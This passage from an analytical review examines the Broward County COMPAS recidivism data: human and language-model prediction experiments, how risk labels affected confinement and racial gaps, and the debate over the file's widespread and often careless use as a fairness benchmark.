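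The Broward data lack the detail needed to test whether more information improves predictions, so Lin and colleagues used two other datasets of people scored with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. Some participants read only age, sex and past arrests, while others read sentences on ten risk factors, such as drinking or employment. The additional information did not help participants much, but it improved the statistical models' predictions. In the dataset with the lowest base rate, the half that participants ranked riskiest included 58 percent of the people who were later reincarcerated, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected from a random half. The half that the tool ranked riskiest included 74 percent, and the half that the regression ranked riskiest included 80 percent.

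Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings. But the data error that Barenstein found gives Lin and colleagues some additional support. The base rate in Dressel and Farid's sample is close to half largely because the two-year file contains too many reoffenders. In the corrected file, 36 percent reoffended. People tended to overpredict reoffending when base rates were low, so they might not have matched COMPAS on a correct sample. However, always predicting no arrest would be right 64 percent of the time in the corrected file, and COMPAS's label was right only 66 percent of the time.

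Lin and colleagues' main results do not separate defendants by race, so they cannot show whether feedback changes the racial gap. No judges took part in either experiment. Judges also hear from lawyers, watch the defendant and bear some responsibility for the outcome, which could make their forecasts better or worse.

### Language models given the same descriptions

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) gave language models the same task. They showed the models 50 descriptions of defendants with their outcomes, then asked for predictions about new defendants. The largest models did slightly worse than COMPAS on one measure of racial equity, whether or not the descriptions included race.

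Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, ran a closer replication with Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants and the wording shown to that study's participants. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo for a yes-or-no answer, gave them no examples, and repeated each test three times with race shown and three times with race hidden.

On average, the models' accuracy was less than two points below that of COMPAS. The best models came close to COMPAS only when given defendants' race, but the effect of including race was inconsistent. GPT-4o became more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants but not for black defendants, while Llama became more accurate for black defendants. In every racial group, all three models predicted more rearrests than occurred, much as people without feedback did in Lin and colleagues' tests with low base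 rates.

Mallari and colleagues report accuracy and the share of defendants predicted to reoffend for each race, but not false positive rates, and two of their statements about those shares are hard to reconcile. They say the models overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants, less for white defendants and least for black defendants. If so, the gap between black and white defendants was smaller in predicted rearrests than in actual rearrests, where it is about 12 points in the full file. But they also say positive predictions were almost 50 percent higher for black defendants than for the other two groups, which would mean a gap of about 19 points or more if the figure refers to shares. The experiment therefore does not show whether these models reproduce the racial pattern of errors found for COMPAS.

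The models agreed with the human majority on 83 to 87 percent of defendants, but with COMPAS on only 60 to 67 percent. When Mallari and colleagues added the COMPAS score and the 20 human opinions to the description, accuracy rose in every group, and the models went from predicting too many rearrests to predicting too few.

Irrelevant changes also affected the models' predictions. Adding a photograph of a face that matched the defendant's recorded race and sex generally made them predict fewer rearrests. A blank placeholder image had nearly the same effect, so the drop came largely from the presence of an image rather than the face it showed.

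Mallari and colleagues also told the models that it was illegal to consider race, sex, age or any other protected characteristic, an instruction that had reduced discrimination in an earlier study of Claude, Anthropic's model. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama almost stopped predicting rearrest, and Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants but less accurate for black defendants. The models also refused to answer more often, especially about black and Hispanic defendants. The instruction is a poor test of removing race alone, because it also forbids the use of age, one of the two best predictors in the file.

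The models of late 2026 are far more capable than these 2024 models, but they would probably predict little better from the same descriptions, since a regression trained on thousands of Broward outcomes was only 68 percent accurate.

### What the scores did to defendants

A forecast affects a defendant only if someone acts on it. If a judge had jailed everyone with a score of 5 or more, the judge would have jailed 1,282 people who were not rearrested and released 841 who were, according to ProPublica's counts with Barenstein's correction. Northpointe set the cutoffs for its labels, so a judge who treats "medium" as a reason for detention adopts a balance between the two errors that no court or legislature chose. These totals apply only to a judge who always follows the score, however, and Judge Hurley said that he had stopped relying on it.

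*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, examines whether judges in Broward County sentenced people to confinement before and after the county adopted COMPAS. The researchers compiled more than ten thousand court records and used a causal graph to compare people with similar cases in the two periods.

After the county began using COMPAS, people rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people rated high risk were much more likely. Overall, confinement became less common for both black and white defendants, but the difference between their confinement rates grew.

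An invented example shows how both things can happen at once. Suppose judges used to confine half of all defendants of either race. After the scores arrive, they confine 60 percent of people with the higher-risk label and 30 percent of the rest. In ProPublica's file, 59 percent of black and 35 percent of white defendants have the label, so

black defendants: 0.59 × 60 + 0.41 × 30 = 48 percent confined

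white defendants: 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 30 = 40 percent confined

Both groups are better off than before, but there is now a racial gap of about 7 points where there was none. The judges in this example treat people with the same label identically, so the whole gap comes from how the labels are distributed across the two groups. Bahl and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to historical data that reflect racial inequality. But any score that rates black defendants as higher risk on average would widen the gap in confinement, whatever the reason.

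The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods. If prosecutors changed their charging practices or the jail ran out of room around the time the scores were introduced, the result could be wrongly attributed to COMPAS. This matters more for the overall fall in confinement than for the contrast between low and high scorers, because a general change would tend to move both groups in the same direction. The contrast also has a weakness. People from the earlier period had no scores, so the researchers had to use court records to identify those comparable to the low and high scorers, and a high score may reflect something that those records omit but a judge would have noticed anyway.

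Comparing defendants just above and just below a boundary between labels avoids both problems. In Northpointe's general-purpose norm group, a raw score of −0.41 falls in decile 4 and a raw score of −0.39 in decile 5. Two defendants with those scores are almost equally risky and come before the same judges in the same months, but one is labelled low risk and the other medium. If people just above the boundary spend ten days longer in jail on average than people just below it, the label is the likely cause, provided that staff did not adjust answers to move particular people across it.

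This design, known as regression discontinuity, can also separate the judges' behaviour from the tool's scoring. If crossing the line added fifteen days for black defendants and five for white defendants, judges would be reacting differently to the same label, and changing the formula could not fix that.

The estimate would hold only near the cutoff, so it would not show how the scores affected defendants who scored a 1 or a 9, or whether COMPAS raised or lowered detention overall. The relevant cutoff may also differ from Northpointe's, as Broward's did in 2010. Even if the effect at the cutoff were the same for both races, the total effect would differ, because a larger share of black defendants score above it.

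## The dispute over using the data as a standard test set

Many researchers use the Broward data to try out new fairness methods on data about real people, not to study COMPAS or the courts. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argued that they should stop, because the data are a poor test of fairness methods and an even worse guide to criminal justice. Five years later, researchers still use the data this way.

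### How widely researchers use the data

In 2019 Barenstein thought ProPublica's data were perhaps the most widely used in fairness research. For *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops, from 2014 to June 2021, for papers with words like "fair", "bias" or "parity" in their titles. That left 558 articles and 226 datasets. COMPAS came second with 81 uses, behind Adult with 118. Adult is an extract from a 1994 US census survey that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000. German Credit, a file of bank loans from the 1970s, came third with 35. More than 100 datasets appeared only once.

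According to *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), researchers still commonly relied on the same three datasets despite known problems such as noisy data and coding mistakes.

### Different data under one name

Two papers that report results "on COMPAS" may differ in the people, inputs and outcomes they used. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 papers, covering 36 datasets. In 47 of the experiments, they could not make even an educated guess at which protected attribute the researchers had used. In a case study of COMPAS, they found that papers used different versions of the file and coded race differently, often without explaining enough for a reader to reconstruct these choices.

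The size of the racial gap in risk labels depends heavily on how a paper codes race. By ProPublica's counts, 59 percent of black defendants, 35 percent of white defendants and 27 percent of the other 1,064 defendants have the higher-risk label. A paper that compares only black and white defendants will find a gap of 24 percentage points. Comparing black defendants with all other defendants gives a gap of 26 points, and comparing white defendants with all other defendants gives 17.

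The inputs vary even more. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for methods that estimate uncertainty, lists 6,167 defendants and 406 features, although ProPublica's two-year file has only 53 columns. The extra features probably come from giving each category, such as each written description of a charge, its own column. The benchmark uses gender, not race, as the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the label from COMPAS's own violence score as an input, so a model trained on its inputs partly copies COMPAS. The paper includes the label because it summarises information that ProPublica did not obtain.

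Researchers also choose different outcomes. Zehlike and colleagues check the original decile scores against the column `two_year_recid`, while Fabris and colleagues list `is_recid` and `is_violent_recid` as the targets. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained their models to predict the COMPAS label itself.

### Bao and colleagues' argument

The critics include specialists in risk assessment as well as computer scientists. One of them, Kristian Lum, had tried out her own method on the same data four years earlier, in her paper with Johndrow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

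1. The recorded outcome is not the truth about who reoffended.
2. Nobody can measure the errors in the record well enough to correct for them.
3. Even a method that was fair on correct data might not make courts fairer, because people decide how to use the scores.
4. Researchers who copy an earlier experiment also copy its value judgements, often without noticing.
5. So researchers should not use the data as a generic test of fairness methods.

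The usual outcome in these experiments measures arrests rather than crimes, and it is also a poor match for decisions about detention before trial. American courts accept little besides flight and violent crime as grounds for such detention, but the outcome includes arrests for many lesser offences. It also includes arrests made after the original case has closed, when the pretrial score has expired and a new arrest should lead to a new assessment.

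Methods for correcting biased labels can't be used here because they require the rate at which each group's offences go unrecorded, and nobody has a record of true offending to compare with the arrests. Bao and colleagues describe similar problems in the data's other columns. One study of criminal justice records found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had designated as black. One COMPAS question asks whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, and ideas about race can influence the answer.

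This matters even to someone who only wants to compare two methods, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 reoffend. The police catch every reoffender in group A but only 60 percent of those in group B, whatever their label. Method 1 gives the higher-risk label to 30 reoffenders and 10 non-reoffenders in each group. Method 2 does the same in group A, but in group B it gives the higher-risk label to only 20 reoffenders and 6 non-reoffenders.

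| False positive rate | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, by arrests or by crimes | 10 / 50 = 20% | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Group B, by arrests | 22 / 70 = 31% | 14 / 70 = 20% |
| Group B, by crimes | 10 / 50 = 20% | 6 / 50 = 12% |

Method 1 has equal false positive rates and method 2 does not, but researchers with only the arrest records would pick method 2 because it seems to have closed the gap completely.

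For the third step, Bao and colleagues point to how courts use risk scores. In 2015, Cook County, Illinois, adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a rival tool with guidelines against using it to recommend detention. The county still recommended detention for people with the highest scores. The label "high risk" also has no fixed meaning. One study found that it corresponded to predicted chances of rearrest ranging from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the tool.

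The fourth step concerns choices that look technical. If a model counts every past conviction, it penalises people for conduct that has since become legal. If its designers aim only to reduce crime, they will tend to favour locking people up over rehabilitating them. One of the critics had reviewed several manuscripts that made a cruder error, treating a high-risk prediction as the result a defendant would want because "high risk" was the positive class in the dataset.

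Bao and colleagues blame the spread of these habits on how computer science conferences work. Researchers sometimes have less than a week during the rebuttal period to add an experiment on a new dataset, so they use any free dataset that records race. Reviewers may reject a paper that lacks the usual datasets, and each paper that includes them strengthens that expectation.

The first two steps are the strongest because they undermine both the comparison of methods and its application to courts. The third is true, but it applies to almost any experiment not run in a real court, and Bao and colleagues give no example of a court or legislature that relied on a benchmark result. Their objection to dividing scores at a cut-off also fits the Broward data poorly. They argue that even the riskiest people have low rates of rearrest, citing a figure of 26 percent for the top scores on the Public Safety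 Assessment in Kentucky. In ProPublica's data, about three-quarters of the people with high COMPAS scores had a new arrest.

### Fabris and colleagues' mixed verdict

Fabris and colleagues judge the data less harshly. They find that COMPAS compares fairly well with the other two most popular datasets, Adult and German Credit. Adult's task, predicting who earns more than $50,000, has little social use. German Credit is half a century old, and its sex column is unusable because one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. COMPAS has a realistic task and data that they described in 2022 as recent, though it is becoming less so, since the county scored these defendants in 2013 and 2014.

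They also credit the data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness. They add that when a researcher uses one of the three standard datasets, readers at least know nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm.

The objections are mostly practical. The file has redundant columns and many missing values, and it does not clearly show who was in jail before trial. ProPublica's filtering does not fix these problems, and there is no standard for further cleaning, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Fabris and colleagues conclude that readers should distrust sweeping claims about the real world based on any of the three datasets, and should look for data suited to the problem.

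### Is a disclaimer enough?

Zehlike and colleagues, who tested their FAIM method on the data, explicitly accept the concerns raised by Bao and colleagues. They say that the data lack reliable ground truth and present their results "only as a technical comparison" with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues. They do not claim that courts should use such tools.

This does not fully address the worry about false lessons for courts. Elsewhere in the paper, Zehlike and colleagues discuss how lawmakers or judges might weigh false positives against false negatives in recidivism prediction, and suggest that FAIM could "operationalize a policy compromise" if courts use such tools and the data are adequate. They also conclude from the Broward data that COMPAS treats women too harshly, which is a claim about the tool rather than their method.

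The technical reason for testing FAIM on COMPAS is weaker than it sounds, because Kleinberg and colleagues used COMPAS only to motivate a theorem. They ran no experiment on the Broward data, so there were no results for FAIM to match. FAIM's test on simulated loan applicants was more informative because the researchers knew each applicant's true score and could see whether the correction moved people towards it.

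*FairlyUncertain* defends its use of COMPAS in a similar way, including the data "for parity" with earlier work while noting "significant concerns with automating criminal justice". But results are comparable only if papers use the same rows, inputs and outcome, and papers often differ in all three. A disclaimer also doesn't correct the labels or keep reviewers from asking for the dataset in later papers.

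A better defence is that the data are a rare public record of a commercial tool in use, with scores and later arrests for the same people. Fabris and colleagues make a similar point when they say the data capture relevant aspects of COMPAS and Broward's justice system. Rho and colleagues could not have used simulated defendants, because they wanted to know how race affects the scores Northpointe actually produced. Bao and colleagues' critique allows for such work, since it targets papers that promote a method rather than those that try to learn something from the data. However, this defence does not help researchers who discard the COMPAS scores and train a new model on the remaining columns.

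### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers show little sign that the criticism has changed how researchers use the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests for unfairness in small groups formed by combining race, age and sex. It names ProPublica's two-year file as its source and applies "standard data preprocessing". Its description of the data mentions the racial disparities that made the data famous, but not the file's 998 extra reoffenders.

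*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* uses the copy of the COMPAS data in AI Fairness 360, an IBM software toolkit, "for reproducibility". The toolkit builds its version from ProPublica's two-year file, so it includes the extra reoffenders. This matters less than usual for the paper's main result, because the identity is algebraic and holds for any table of predictions and outcomes. The paper also reports that existing fairness methods mostly move unfairness from one measure to another, and the errors in the file could affect the size of those shifts.

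A more serious problem affects *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), whose neural network was almost certainly given an input that reveals the outcome. The paper uses all 7,214 defendants and reports that this network, an ordinary one with no fairness constraint, predicts recidivism with 96.64 percent accuracy. Lin and colleagues' regression reached 68 percent on these data, and more complex models have done little better. The file contains columns that could reveal the outcome, including `is_recid`, which also marks new offences.

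The paper then assigns a fairness measure to each of three imagined parties (public safety advocates, civil rights organisations and social workers) and finds that satisfying them lowers accuracy by between 0.5 and 3.7 points. Readers can learn almost nothing about the real conflict from these figures, because the model has in effect seen the answers. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their fairness conditions are compatible when prediction is perfect, and this model comes close to that. The paper's framework also defines class 1 as the favourable outcome, but class 1 in its COMPAS data means recidivism, the kind of mistake Bao and colleagues complained about. The paper cites neither Bao and colleagues nor Barenstein.

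The same habits are explicit in two other papers from 2025. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* says that its benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning for fairness research", although Fabris and colleagues had said the opposite about COMPAS three years earlier. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* treats results on COMPAS as insight into how fairness methods work "within the law context", but the data are arrest records from one county and can't support a conclusion that broad.

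### Replacements

The closest substitute is a dataset on people paroled in Georgia, released in 2021 by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, used it to test whether racial gaps in a model's predictions could be due to chance. He split the data into 250 parts and tested each model on every part in turn, after training it on the other 249. This gave him 250 values of each fairness measure for each race, and he used a t-test to compare the races.

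The four types of model Joshi tried were right 66 to 74 percent of the time. Among people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly predicted recidivism for black people more often than for white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Joshi reports that predictive parity failed in the opposite direction, to the disadvantage of white people, by 1 to 5 points. With the new data, as in the old dispute, which group appears to be treated unfairly depends on the measure used.

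The gaps may be right, but Joshi's test overstates how certain they are. For one model, white people got the favourable prediction 4.9 percentage points more often, with a test statistic of 87. He says the data has 250,000 observations. If half were black and half white, and about half of each group got the favourable prediction, the standard error would be about 0.2 points and the statistic about 25. The institute's file has about 26,000 people, which would lower the statistic to about 8, still far too large to be due to chance.

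Parole data share most of the problems that Bao and colleagues found in pretrial data. The outcome depends on whom the authorities catch, and parole officers watch some people more closely than others. Someone who goes back to prison for breaking a parole rule has little chance to be arrested for a new crime, so that person can look like a success in the data. The inputs include prior arrests, which reflect earlier policing. A parole board also chooses who is in the data, much as judges influence who is free to reoffend in Broward.

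Other researchers want the field to stop relying on a few datasets. Fabris and colleagues published short descriptions of more than 200 datasets, so that researchers can search by subject and task. *Bias Begins with Data* offers FairGround, a collection of 136 test scenarios with software that prepares the data in a documented way. This should keep papers from using different data under one name, and a method that works in many scenarios is less likely to owe its success to the quirks of one dataset. But FairGround can't fix the COMPAS data's use of arrests to measure crime.

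Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for researchers who only need to show that a method works. In a simulation, the researcher knows who really reoffended and can vary how often the police miss reoffenders. However, the researcher can also, even unintentionally, invent data that suit the method, a problem that real data avoid.

A better dataset may not replace an old one. Researchers built Folktables, a newer set of US census data, to improve on Adult. *FairlyUncertain* includes both. It keeps Adult and COMPAS because earlier papers used them.
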